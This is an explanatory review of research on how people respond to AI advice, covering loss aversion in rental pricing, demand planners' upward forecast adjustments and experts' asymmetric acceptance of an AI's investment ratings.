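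The observed pattern appears when the host also gives changes in the chance of renting only half their proper weight. Smith School of Business states this extra assumption, that people are more sensitive to changes in price than to changes in probability. It is plausible because the host sees the lower price on every booking but notices a better chance of renting only as fewer empty nights over a long period.

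But given this premise, loss aversion may not be needed. In the last row of the table, the host has no loss aversion and still refuses the cut, because the host gives so little weight to changes in probability. Without loss aversion, the host refuses the cut when those changes get less than about 38% of their proper weight. When losses count double, the host refuses the cut and accepts the increase at any weight below about 62%. Loss aversion therefore makes the pattern easier to produce, but the pattern requires neglect of probability. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

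Another explanation involves no distorted preferences. The students had just learned that similar units rented at prices from $110 to $170, and some may have concluded that their unit was about equally likely to rent at any price in that range. If a student thinks the chance of renting is 0.7 at every price, cutting the price from $150 to $130 would appear to lose $14 in expected revenue, and raising it from $110 to $130 would appear to gain $14. A student trying to maximize expected revenue would therefore refuse the cut and accept the increase.

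The student's belief would still be wrong, and the recommendation is some evidence against it. An advisor who knows the market and suggests a lower price implies that the unit may not rent at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the student should lower the estimated chance of renting at the higher price, by an amount that depends on how reliable the advisor seems. A student who refuses to cut the price may therefore have learned too little from the advice, which is a different mistake from being too afraid of a loss.

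Real hosts may react similarly. Practitioners told Smith School of Business that Airbnb hosts often believe the site's pricing tool sets their prices too low, because people value what they own more highly than what others own, a bias known as the endowment effect. The students did not own the units they were pricing, so the effect was probably weaker in the laboratory, and real hosts might resist cuts even more strongly. However, real hosts also see how often their flat stands empty, which could make them more willing to lower the price.

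### Loss compared with what?

A loss is relative to a reference point, which in the account above is the host's own first price. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use the recommendation as the reference point instead. In their model, people experience departing from the recommendation as a loss, so they follow it more than its accuracy justifies.

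Suppose a website mistakenly recommends $150 when $130 would be best, and the host has not yet thought of a price. If the host treats $150 as the starting point, and counts losses double and changes in probability at half their size, then by the same calculation lowering the price to $130 feels like −7, so the host keeps the mistaken price. If the website had mistakenly recommended $110, raising the price to $130 would feel like +3, and the host would correct the mistake.

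So the same preferences can lead hosts to charge too much whether they form their own price first or start from the AI's. Hosts who form their own price first reject good advice to charge less (underreliance), while those who start from the AI's price accept bad advice to charge too much (overreliance).

The students in the rental-price experiment always chose a price before seeing the advice. On a website that fills in the recommended price automatically, many owners will not have chosen a price first, so the experiment is a poor guide to how they will behave. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm could improve decisions by strategically withholding some recommendations, which would leave the person without a reference point in those cases.

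### Why did the AI advisor meet less resistance?

Jenkin's team suggest that people see AI advisors as more competent than human ones at tasks that involve a lot of data. This could explain why students were somewhat more willing to follow the AI in general, and why the AI helped particularly with price cuts. A host can see the benefit of a higher price immediately, but the benefit of a lower one depends entirely on the advisor being right about the chance of renting, so confidence in the advisor should matter more for cuts.

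People may also take bad news better from a machine. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found in *Bad News?* that consumers responded better to a worse-than-expected offer if it came from an AI, and better to a better-than-expected offer if it came from a person. In their example, someone takes an Uber downtown and finds that the ride back costs three times as much. The customer is more likely to buy the ride and be satisfied if an AI agent presents the price. Consumers assume that an AI is neither selfish nor kind, so they don't resent it for a bad offer or feel grateful to it for a good one.

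The comparison is loose, because a company that triples a fare profits from it, while a pricing advisor has no obvious selfish reason to recommend a lower price. When the advice is to charge more, an AI should be at least as persuasive as a person if perceived competence matters, but a person should be more persuasive if perceived intentions matter, because the recommendation is good news. A clear comparison of the two advisors on price increases alone would help to decide between these explanations.

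Garvey and colleagues see an ethical problem here, since a company could use an AI to get customers to accept poor offers. In the rental-price experiment, the weaker resistance helped, but only because every recommendation was good.

### Asking for an explanation

Only about half the students asked for an explanation, though one might help people who reject good advice, especially if they misunderstand how price affects the chance of renting. The students asked an AI for an explanation less often than they asked a human. Many who asked still kept their first price.

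The researchers suggest students may have considered the AI competent but unlikely to give an explanation they could understand. AI explanations typically include probabilities, which people find hard to use in a decision. If students already gave too little weight to changes in the chance of renting, an explanation made up mostly of such probabilities would have been unlikely to persuade them.

The students chose whether to ask for an explanation, so the small effect of asking could understate the effect of explanations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an explanation makes any student 20 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. Without one, doubtful students would follow it 40% of the time and trusting students 60%. If only the doubtful students ask, both groups follow the advice 60% of the time, and explanations appear to have no effect. To measure the effect properly,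 an experimenter has to assign explanations at random.

People may also fail to ask for an explanation because they underestimate its value to them. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with lending decisions. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one experiment in which an AI labeled a loan "high risk", possibly because the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent the two years earning a professional certificate full time.

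This information makes the explanation more valuable. If the AI marked the applicant down for the gap, the lender now knows it was probably too pessimistic. If the AI had some other reason, the certificate does little to remove the concern. Participants did not anticipate this and offered too little for the explanation.

In Chan's main experiment, explanations could reveal that the AI penalized borrowers who were women or not white. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know whether the AI did this.

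The students pricing fictitious flats had no such reason to avoid explanations, but they also had little private knowledge to combine with them. A real owner who knows about a local festival could ask why the website recommends $130, see that the reasons don't include the festival, and sensibly charge more. Explanations may therefore be more useful to real hosts than to the students, although Chan's results suggest that real hosts might not realize this.

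### Do people use AI more when they might lose money?

Several researchers have varied whether the payment for a task threatens people with a loss or offers them a gain, then measured how they use AI. These experiments can show whether a threatened loss affects people's attitude to AI, but not whether it explains the resistance to price cuts, because they don't vary whether the advice is to raise or lower a number.

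Bizer and colleagues ran one of the simplest versions, with 200 students at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The students first did a tedious coding task to earn some money. Half of them received a €5 note and then had to make an investment decision that could cost them €3. The other half earned €2 and could win another €3. Everyone chose between a robo-advisor (an investment algorithm) and a human expert:

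| | Threat of loss | Chance of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | €5 | €2 |
| With the algorithm | 30% chance of losing €3 | 70% chance of winning €3 |
| With the expert | 40% chance of losing €3 | 60% chance of winning €3 |
| Average final amount with the algorithm | €4.10 | €4.10 |
| Average final amount with the expert | €3.80 | €3.80 |
| Students who chose the algorithm | 77% | 91% |

Fewer students chose the algorithm under the threat of loss, although it was always the better choice and the possible final amounts and their probabilities were identical in the two conditions. The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but with 100 students in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 24 points. Bizer and colleagues had expected the threat of loss to make more students choose the algorithm, as loss aversion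 predicts. The expert's average loss is €0.30 larger than the algorithm's, and if losses count double, that difference feels like €0.60.

Bizer and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding algorithms more when the consequences seem serious, a pattern some of them had found in earlier experiments. Losing €3 they have earned may seem more serious to people than failing to win €3. On this account, fear of a loss affects the choice by making people want a human in charge, not by making them compare the odds more carefully.

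Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, found nearly the opposite. Their participants could delegate a decision task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred the human, even if the AI had done better on the task. When poor performance cost them money they already had, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. This held for tasks of different complexity and different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman present evidence that the threat of loss made people more aware of the situation, which reduced the bias against the AI.

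In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) report that people preferred to delegate to an AI rather than a human, especially when the decisions involved losses. The two papers differ on whom people generally prefer, but in both, a possible loss shifted the preference towards the AI.

People can also rely on an AI too much when they face losses. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, gave online participants two on-screen dials with 24 settings each. Each of the 576 combinations had a hidden value, and participants tried combinations until they were satisfied with the best one they had found. They did two of these tasks alone, then two in which an AI helper controlled one of the dials. The helper was a simple search program that had no access to the hidden values either.

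For about half the 397 participants the values were positive and they tried to gain points. For the others the values were negative and they tried to lose as few as possible. Scores are adjusted for the difficulty of each task and added up over two tasks:

| Change after the AI helper joined | Loss framing | Gain framing |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tried | −20.0 | −6.1 |
| Adjusted score | −0.186 | −0.029 |

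The drop in score under loss framing was statistically significant, but it was only about 5% of the average score participants got alone (3.72). The drop under gain framing could easily be due to chance. Gurney and colleagues conclude that people facing losses trust the helper too much.

This is possible, but participants always did the solo tasks first, so they may have searched less later because they were tired or bored. The timing suggests that tiredness and boredom were not the whole reason, since the number of combinations tried fell by 5.1 when the helper was introduced, compared with 1.7 between the two solo tasks and 0.9 between the two tasks with the helper. However, participants facing losses had searched harder when they worked alone, so they had more room to cut back and may have been more tired. Their larger drop does not necessarily mean that they trusted the AI more.

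Bizer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2023), in which the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in human recommendations but not in a computer's. Altogether, the results do not agree:

| Experiment | What was measured | Effect of possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Candrian and Scherer | Delegation to an AI or a human | Stronger preference for the AI |
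| Bockstedt and Buckman | Delegation to an AI or a human | Preference for the human disappeared |
| Gurney and colleagues | Effort and results with an AI helper | Less effort and worse results |
| Lin and colleagues | Trust in recommendations | No effect on trust in a computer |
| Bizer and colleagues | Choice of an algorithm or an expert | Fewer chose the algorithm |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how participants already viewed the advice under gains. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants were strongly biased against the AI, so a threatened loss could reduce that bias a lot. In Bizer and colleagues' experiment, 91% chose the algorithm under gains, so that share could rise by at most nine percentage points. The students also saw the exact odds, so paying more attention would not have told them much. This explains why the threat of loss did not make them more likely to choose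 the algorithm, but not why it made them less likely to.

Most of these results suggest that AI does relatively well compared with humans when people face a loss, which fits the finding that an AI advisor reduced the resistance to price cuts. None of them supports a simple rule that loss aversion makes people reject AI advice. In studies of investment advice, researchers found a different asymmetry, between advice to accept and advice to reject, and ruled out loss aversion as its cause.

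### How to separate direction from loss

The rental-price experiment gave business students a single hypothetical task, so experienced hosts with their own money at stake may behave differently. A more basic limitation is that a lower price is also worse for the host, so the experiment can't show whether people resist lower numbers in general or only numbers that make them worse off.

One way to find out would be to repeat it with tenants as well as hosts. A tenant bidding for a flat faces the same trade-off in reverse, since offering more improves the chance of getting the flat but costs more. The two explanations make the same predictions for hosts and opposite ones for tenants:

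| Advice | If people resist lower numbers | If people resist worse prices |
|---|---|---|
| Host should charge less | More resistance | More resistance |
| Host should charge more | Less resistance | Less resistance |
| Tenant should offer less | More resistance | Less resistance |
| Tenant should offer more | Less resistance | More resistance |

Researchers could also test loss aversion with quantities that are neither good nor bad for the person. Someone who estimates the distance between two cities loses nothing by saying 300 miles instead of 350. If people still moved less towards advice below their own estimate, loss aversion could not be the reason.

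An experimenter could test the other explanations for the students' behavior by varying what hosts see. One group would see only the recommended price, as before. A second would also see the chance of renting at each price, which should remove the resistance if it comes from a mistaken belief that the unit will rent at any price in the range. A third would see the expected revenue, $75 at the old price and $91 at the new one. These hosts wouldn't have to weigh price against probability themselves, so this should also help those who understand the chances but give them too little weight. If hosts still refused to lower the price, an aversion to charging less would be a more convincing explanation.

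Such a test should also include bad recommendations. Someone reluctant to lower a price will reject good advice to lower it, but the reluctance also protects them from bad advice. When all the advice is good, as in the rental-price experiment, this reluctance can only look harmful, but it may be quite useful if a website tends to recommend prices that are too low.

Researchers could study this question outside the laboratory using shops' pricing software. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined why managers at the fashion chain Zara departed from a system's recommendations for clearance markdowns. A manager who intends to cut a price by 30% might see a recommendation to cut it by 20% or by 40%. If researchers recorded the intended price first, they could compare how managers respond to advice in each direction, then check which changes brought in more money. Demand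 forecasts allow a similar comparison, and a higher forecast is not necessarily better for the planner who makes it.

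## When people change an AI's forecast, are increases and decreases equally sound?

Shops and manufacturers forecast how much of each product they will sell, often for thousands of products at once. Software usually produces the first forecast from past sales. Employees called demand planners can then raise it, lower it or leave it alone, often after meeting colleagues from sales, marketing and production. They may know about something the software has no record of, such as a strike at a competitor's factory.

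In the rental-price experiment, the researchers chose whether each student's advice was to go up or down. Planners choose the direction themselves, so they raise and lower forecasts in different circumstances. If their increases turn out worse, the reason may be that they handle good news badly, or that the news that leads them to raise a forecast is less reliable. But researchers can later use actual sales to check whether each change helped.

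Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, measure a change by the share of the software's error that it corrects:

share corrected = (planner's forecast − software's forecast) / (actual sales − software's forecast)

Suppose the software forecasts 100 and the shop sells 120:

| Planner's forecast | Share corrected | Type of change | Effect on accuracy |
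|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −0.5 | Wrong direction | Worse |
| 110 | 0.5 | Undershoot | Better |
| 130 | 1.5 | Overshoot | Better |
| 150 | 2.5 | Overshoot | Worse |

A change in the right direction always makes the forecast more accurate if it is too small, but one that is too large can make it less accurate.

### Changes to simple statistical forecasts

The best-known field study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' changes improved accuracy on average. But increases were much less likely to help than decreases, and more often went in the wrong direction. Large changes tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often reduced it.

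The software was simple. It used versions of exponential smoothing, an average of past sales that gives recent sales the most weight, or Focus forecasting, which tries several basic rules and keeps the one that would have worked best recently. Neither method accounts for planned promotions.

An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives a detailed breakdown. Three of the companies were manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) that forecast monthly and changed most of their forecasts. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly and changed about a tenth. Errors here are percentages of actual sales:

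| | Manufacturers, increases | Manufacturers, decreases | Retailer, increases | Retailer, decreases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error before the change | 29.1% | 46.9% | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% | 64.9% | 28.5% |
| Median error before the change | 20.2% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Median error after the change | 17.6% | 15.7% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% | 50.6% | 20.5% |

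When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they were about as likely to make it worse as to improve it. The manufacturers' increases lowered the median error, but a minority of very damaging ones pushed up the average error, which makes the increases look worse than they typically were.

Measuring error as a percentage of sales also exaggerates the asymmetry. If a shop sells 100 units, a forecast of 200 is off by 100%, but if it sells 200, a forecast of 100 is off by only 50%. A forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount, so percentage error makes increases look worse. The share of changes in the wrong direction doesn't have this problem and still shows an asymmetry, but for the manufacturers the gap is only about six percentage points.

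The software's poor forecasts also made the planners' decreases look good. The forecasts they cut were usually well above actual sales, so there was a large error to correct. At the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal the latest week's would have been more accurate than either the software's forecasts or the planners'.

The manufacturers' larger changes were more often in the right direction than their smaller ones. The figures were 74% and 55% for increases, and 79% and 63% for decreases. Fildes and colleagues think planners make bigger changes when they have more reliable information, and small ones to hedge when they are unsure.

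*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) later pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, with considerable variation between datasets. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while decreases, especially large ones, usually made them better. These were also changes to statistical forecasts. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), which summarizes the same research, contrasts statistical forecasts with planners' use of judgment.

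The reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Instead, they seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. This weakens the usual case for letting people change forecasts.

Increases are not always worse, however. *Humans vs Large Language Models* (2023) compared how people and language models adjusted retail forecasts, and found that increases were associated with lower error on average. The sales histories contained many promotions, so many forecasts needed to be raised.

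### Changes to machine-learning forecasts

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million machine-learning forecasts from a large European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day in 2019. Planners made large increases more often than large decreases, but the increases were often inaccurate, while the decreases were generally more accurate. On average, the planners did not improve the forecasts.

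*Trust the machine!*, an account by KLU, the German university where two of the researchers worked, adds that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that only half of the changes helped. Planners tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts, which the AI had already taken into account. This looks like correlation neglect. A planner who sees a forecast of 150 ice creams and adds 50 because the weekend will be hot may not realize that the forecast already includes 50 extra for the heat.

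Planners' chance of improving the forecast rose to more than 70% when they had information that was unavailable to the AI, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans.

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Operations Management*, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius examined whether planners change forecasts differently when the forecasts come from an AI. They ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (2026), a summary from the University of Arkansas, reports that people lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller changes as the algorithm improved.

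This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that their increases were as good as their decreases. A planner who raises every low forecast by twice as much as necessary still moves it in the right direction.

In the laboratory, McKinley and colleagues found that calling the algorithm an AI had no significant effect by itself. In the field, the retailer's planners made larger changes to the AI's forecasts than to the old model's. The laboratory comparison isolates the effect of the label better, because the planners were also getting used to a new system. In both settings, poor performance led to larger changes if the forecasts came from an AI, apparently because people had expected more of it.

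### Why are increases less accurate?

Even if planners handle good and bad news equally well, a general tendency to forecast too high is enough to make their increases worse than their decreases.

Suppose the software correctly forecasts sales of 100, and a planner's own estimate is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. The planner raises half the forecasts to 120 and cuts the other half to 80, so both are off by 20. If the planner also adds 10 to every estimate, the final forecasts become 130 and 90. The increases are then off by 30, but the cuts are off by only 10 because the extra 10 corrects part of their error.

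The figures from the four companies fit this account fairly well. When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median forecast went from 9.8% too low to 9.4% too high. When the retailer's planners did so, it went from about right to 39.2% too high. After cuts, the median forecast was close to actual sales, at 2.2% too low for the manufacturers and 3.6% too low for the retailer.

Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners aim too high because of optimism, the tendency to expect good outcomes more often than they happen. Planners do raise forecasts more often than they lower them. For example, *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2009) reports that experts forecasting sales of medicines in 37 countries made mostly upward changes.

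Evidence on promotions, where optimism should be easy to see, is mixed. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe a study of a manufacturer whose managers often raised forecasts too much for promotions. They also describe research by De Baets and Harvey in which people forecast too little for promotions and too much for normal periods. General optimism would not explain the low forecasts for promotions.

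Incentives could also explain why planners bias forecasts upward in one company and downward in another. A marketing manager who wants plenty of stock for a campaign benefits from a high forecast, while a salesperson who earns a bonus for beating the forecast benefits from a low one. Fildes and colleagues cite a survey in which 70.4% of American respondents preferred to forecast too low, and a British one in which neither direction was more popular. To test this explanation, researchers would need to know how each company pays and judges its planners.

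Planners may also overreact to the last error. If a product usually sells 100 units and happens to sell 140 one week, a planner may raise the next forecast to 140 just as sales return to normal. People seem to do something similar when they order stock with help from a language model. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants often departed from the model's recommendation right after a spike in demand, although their changes improved the results.

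Reacting to the last error can explain why many changes are bad, but not why increases are worse. A planner who overreacts equally to high and low sales will make equally bad changes in both directions. For increases to be worse, planners would have to react more strongly when sales exceed the forecast, perhaps because empty shelves lead to complaints.

The records cast doubt on the explanation that planners foresaw real events and only got the timing wrong. If a promotion started a month late, an increase that was wrong in March should be right in April. But at the manufacturers, 43.3% of increases that followed a change in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction.

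### A good order can be a bad forecast

The remaining explanation is that planners would rather have too much stock than too little. This may be reasonable. Suppose customers are equally likely to want 80, 100 or 120 sandwiches from a shop tomorrow. The shop makes $3 on each sandwich it sells and loses $1 on each one it throws away.

| | Planner enters 100 | Planner enters 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error | 13.3 sandwiches | 20 sandwiches |
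| Profit if demand is 80 | $220 | $200 |
| Profit if demand is 100 | $300 | $280 |
| Profit if demand is 120 | $300 | $360 |
| Average profit | $273 | $280 |

If the shop makes as many sandwiches as the planner enters, 120 is the better decision, even though it is a less accurate forecast. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the planner should have kept the software's forecast of 100.

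Raising a forecast to guard against a shortage can lower profit when other software also adds a safety margin. Suppose the ordering system adds 20 to whatever forecast it receives. With a forecast of 100, the shop makes 120 sandwiches and earns $280 on average. If the planner has already raised the forecast to 120 to guard against the same shortage, the shop makes 140 and earns only $260.

Fildes and colleagues found that in many periods the retailer's planners recorded the amount they wanted to stock as their forecast, which probably explains much of the retailer's upward bias.

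Fahimnia and colleagues demonstrated the effect in an experiment with 368 participants, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants saw 30 weeks of sales and forecast sales for the next week. They knew they should give the most likely figure, that other departments would deal with stock, and that their pay depended on accuracy. Some also learned the retailer's service-level target, which was to avoid running out of stock in 98.5% of periods.

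The target raised the forecasts, although it should have made no difference. For a product with a long shelf life, forecasts for ordinary weeks were 3.4% too high on average with the target and 0.3% too low without it. For weeks with promotions, they were 7.2% too high with the target and 1.2% too low without it. A target of 85%, which people in the industry consider low, did not have this effect.

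Fahimnia and colleagues varied the target, so a difference in participants' natural optimism is an unlikely explanation. But participants may not have been thinking only about shortages. Fahimnia and colleagues suggest that some took a high target as a sign that the retailer was well run and its promotions would succeed, which would be a mistaken belief about sales rather than a preference for extra stock.

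Researchers can't distinguish these motives in company records from accuracy alone, because optimism, incentives and fear of shortages can all make forecasts too high. In *Estimating Loss Functions of Experts*, Franses, Legerstee and Paap (2011) tried a more indirect method that estimates a preference for surplus separately from a constant bias. Someone who fears shortages should add a larger margin when sales are harder to predict, while someone with a constant bias adds the same amount regardless. They found substantial evidence that experts treated forecasting too little as worse than forecasting too much. However, optimism might also grow when sales are uncertain, since there is more room for wishful thinking, and researchers using this method would then mistake it for caution.

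The best evidence that accuracy and profit can differ comes from *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops where an algorithm decided how much to stock. Letting the chain's merchants change the forecasts the algorithm used raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with full automation.

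Their web appendix shows that almost all the gain came from the fifth of products that earned the most. The merchants' changes also reduced forecast error for the higher-earning half of products, but made no clear difference to accuracy for the rest. The extra profit therefore came at least partly from better forecasts, and the experiment doesn't show that merchants gained by deliberately forecasting too high.

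The appendix also explains why people with useful information can still make forecasts worse. Changing a forecast adds some random error of the planner's own:

variance of final error = variance of software's error + variance of changes + 2 × covariance of changes and software's error

The covariance is negative when people tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The variance falls only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the variance that the changes add. In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and the merchants' information removed 4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,768, but it would have risen if the information had been half as good.

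### Correcting the changes afterwards

A company can reduce the upward bias without knowing its cause. It can compare planners' past changes with actual sales, calculate how much of a typical change was justified, and apply the same proportion in future:

corrected forecast = a × software's forecast + b × planner's change

The company estimates *a* and *b* by regression, separately for increases and decreases. Suppose *a* is 1, and *b* is 0.4 for increases and 0.9 for decreases. If the software forecasts 100 and the planner raises it to 150, the corrected forecast is 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 120. If the planner lowers it to 70, the corrected forecast is 100 − 0.9 × 30 = 73.

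Fildes and colleagues tested this correction in the four-company study. They estimated the weights from about the first 80% of each company's data and applied them to the rest:

| Average error | Manufacturers, increases | Manufacturers, decreases | Retailer, increases | Retailer, decreases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| After planner's change | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
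| After correction | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |

The correction removed most of the damage from increases and kept the benefit of decreases. But for the manufacturers' increases, it only brought the average error back to about that of the software alone. Banning the smaller half of the changes did not help, because it left the large, harmful increases in place and removed small decreases that had been useful.

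In the 2025 reanalysis, Fildes and colleagues also found that a statistical debiasing procedure improved the planners' forecasts. But if planners have been adding a safety margin on purpose, the company has to put that margin back when it orders stock, or it will run out more often. Planners may also change their behavior once they know about the correction. For example, a planner who learns that the software keeps only 40% of each increase can add 125 units to get 50.

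## Does it matter whether the AI says yes or no?

Flat owners and demand planners adjust a number, but much AI advice concerns a choice between two options, such as whether to invest in a company or release a defendant. In one set of studies, investment experts tended to follow an AI's advice to reject a project but not its advice to accept one. They may have doubted that the AI could recognize a good investment. Or people may fear the consequences of going against advice and being wrong, which could also make them respond differently to a yes and a no.

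### Advice on investments

Basu, Dennis and colleagues ran two randomized experiments, a field study and a series of interviews on how experts use AI advice about investments. They report in *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* that advice not to invest significantly changed the experts' evaluations, while advice to invest had no significant effect. Their explanation runs like this:

1. Experts judge an investment partly by explicit criteria, which someone can write down and check, such as whether the company has published a budget. They also rely on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as a feeling for whether the founders' vision is realistic.
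2. Experts believe that AI is good at applying explicit criteria but doubt that it can use tacit knowledge.
3. A project that fails the explicit criteria is a bad investment whatever its other qualities. The AI can therefore be right to reject it without any tacit knowledge, so experts accept the advice.
4. A good investment has to satisfy both kinds of criteria. Experts don't think the AI can establish this, so its advice to invest prompts them to examine the tacit side themselves, and they often end up disagreeing with it.

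Similar beliefs appear in venture capital. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people introducing AI tools in the industry. They identified conviction and gut feelings as key human strengths, and found that humans still make the final investment decisions.

The same team had published detailed figures from a field study in 2021. Basu, Garimella and colleagues, in *Human Decision Making in AI Augmented Systems*, collected data on 2,783 initial coin offerings, in which startups raise money by selling new crypto tokens. On the website ICObench, an algorithm rated each project on observable facts about its team, product presentation and marketing. Experts could see this rating before they gave their own, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers analyzed projects with low and high AI ratings separately:

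| | AI rating up to 4.3 | AI rating above 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of expert ratings | 6,891 | 2,448 |
| Change in expert rating for each extra point from the AI | +1.14 | −2.02 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.29 to 1.98 | −6.02 to 1.98 |

Among projects with low AI ratings, experts gave higher ratings when the AI did. Among those with high AI ratings, there was no significant relationship, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as it was for low ratings. The analysis also compares high ratings only with each other. An expert who regards every project above 4.3 as promising might treat a 4.4 and a 4.8 alike, even though the AI influenced both judgments. The field data are therefore decent evidence that low ratings influenced experts, but weak evidence that high ratings did not. The randomized experiments are a better test of whether low and high ratings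 differ in their influence.

Gies College of Business' *Does artificial intelligence bias human decision making?* (2020), an article from the school where three of the researchers worked, describes what happened when the AI was wrong. Experts were fairly good at spotting poor projects that it had overrated. When it underrated good projects, they overwhelmingly agreed with it. In other words, they relied too much on its rejections. (In an experiment on screening innovations, written reasons also made people more likely to comply with an AI's rejections.)

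Ignoring the high ratings probably did little harm to the experts' accuracy. The algorithm was about as good as chance at telling projects that succeeded from those that failed, and the experts were only slightly better. A project counted as a success if its token was still trading at some price a year later, and about four-fifths failed.

### Should a "yes" count for less?

If experts are right about what the AI can do, giving less weight to its advice to invest than to its advice not to invest can be rational. Suppose that 80 of 100 projects meet the explicit criteria for a good investment, and 20 of those 80 also meet the tacit ones. The AI checks only the explicit criteria, and does so without error. Before seeing its advice, an expert should give each project a 20% chance of being good. A "no" lowers that chance to 0%, while a "yes" raises it only to 25% (20 out of 80).

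But the expert shouldn't ignore the "yes" completely. The average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by how often each piece of advice occurs, has to equal the original 20%. So if a "no" lowers the estimate, a "yes" must raise it.

The "yes" can also be the more informative answer. If only 25 of the 100 projects meet the explicit criteria, and 20 of these are good, a "no" still lowers the chance from 20% to 0%, but a "yes" raises it to 80%. The AI has no more tacit knowledge than before, but so few projects pass its test that a "yes" is strong evidence that a project is good. An expert who ignored the "yes" because the AI can't judge vision would make a serious mistake here.

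The experts' beliefs about AI also have to be accurate. They were roughly right about the ICObench algorithm, which used only observable facts. The same reasoning could mislead them about a system that uses evidence they think only people can judge.

### Is it loss aversion?

In 2021 the researchers attributed the experts' behavior partly to loss aversion. Most coin offerings fail, so an expert who fears losses should pay particular attention to a warning.

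The researchers later rejected fear of losing money as the explanation, because experts did not give extra weight to warnings that came from a person. Losing $1,000 hurts just as much whether a human or an AI advised against the investment, so that fear should have made experts give extra weight to both kinds of warning.

This is a good argument if the human advice had some influence. *Asymmetric Influence in AI-Augmented Systems* (Basu, Garimella and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the field study, reported that the experts who followed low AI ratings were not influenced by other human experts at all. Someone who ignores all human advice will show no asymmetry in response to it, however loss-averse they are. So the comparison in the field data can't rule out loss aversion, although a comparison in the experiments could.

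The argument also applies only to losses of money. People might instead dislike being wrong after going against a recommendation, and dislike it more with some advisors than with others.

### When errors against the advice hurt more

The model by McLaughlin and Spiess takes the recommendation as the reference point. In it, an error made against the recommendation hurts λ (lambda) times as much as the same error made in agreement with it, where λ is greater than 1.

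Take a doctor who has to decide whether to order a test. Testing a healthy patient is a false alarm, with cost F. Failing to test an ill one is a missed case, with cost M. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, after the doctor has considered all the evidence, including the AI's advice. The expected costs are:

- ordering the test: (1 − p) × F
- not ordering it: p × M

The doctor should order the test if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

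p > F / (F + M)

Now suppose the AI advises against the test. If the doctor orders it anyway and the patient is healthy, the error feels λ times as bad, so λF replaces F:

p > λF / (λF + M)

If the AI advises the test, the doctor instead feels a missed case λ times as strongly:

p > F / (F + λM)

With λ = 2, the doctor orders the test if the probability of illness is above these thresholds:

| | Both errors cost the same (F = 1, M = 1) | A missed case costs three times as much (F = 1, M = 3) |
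|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 |
| After advice not to test | 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 | 2/(2 + 3) = 2/5 |
| After advice to test | 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 | 1/(1 + 6) = 1/7 |

A doctor who regards a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm should test any patient with more than a 25% chance of being ill. But this doctor sends home a patient with a 30% chance after the AI advises against testing, and tests a patient with only a 20% chance after the AI advises testing. Both decisions are mistakes, because these probabilities already include what the doctor learned from the AI. The advice should change the doctor's estimate of the probability, but not the threshold for testing.

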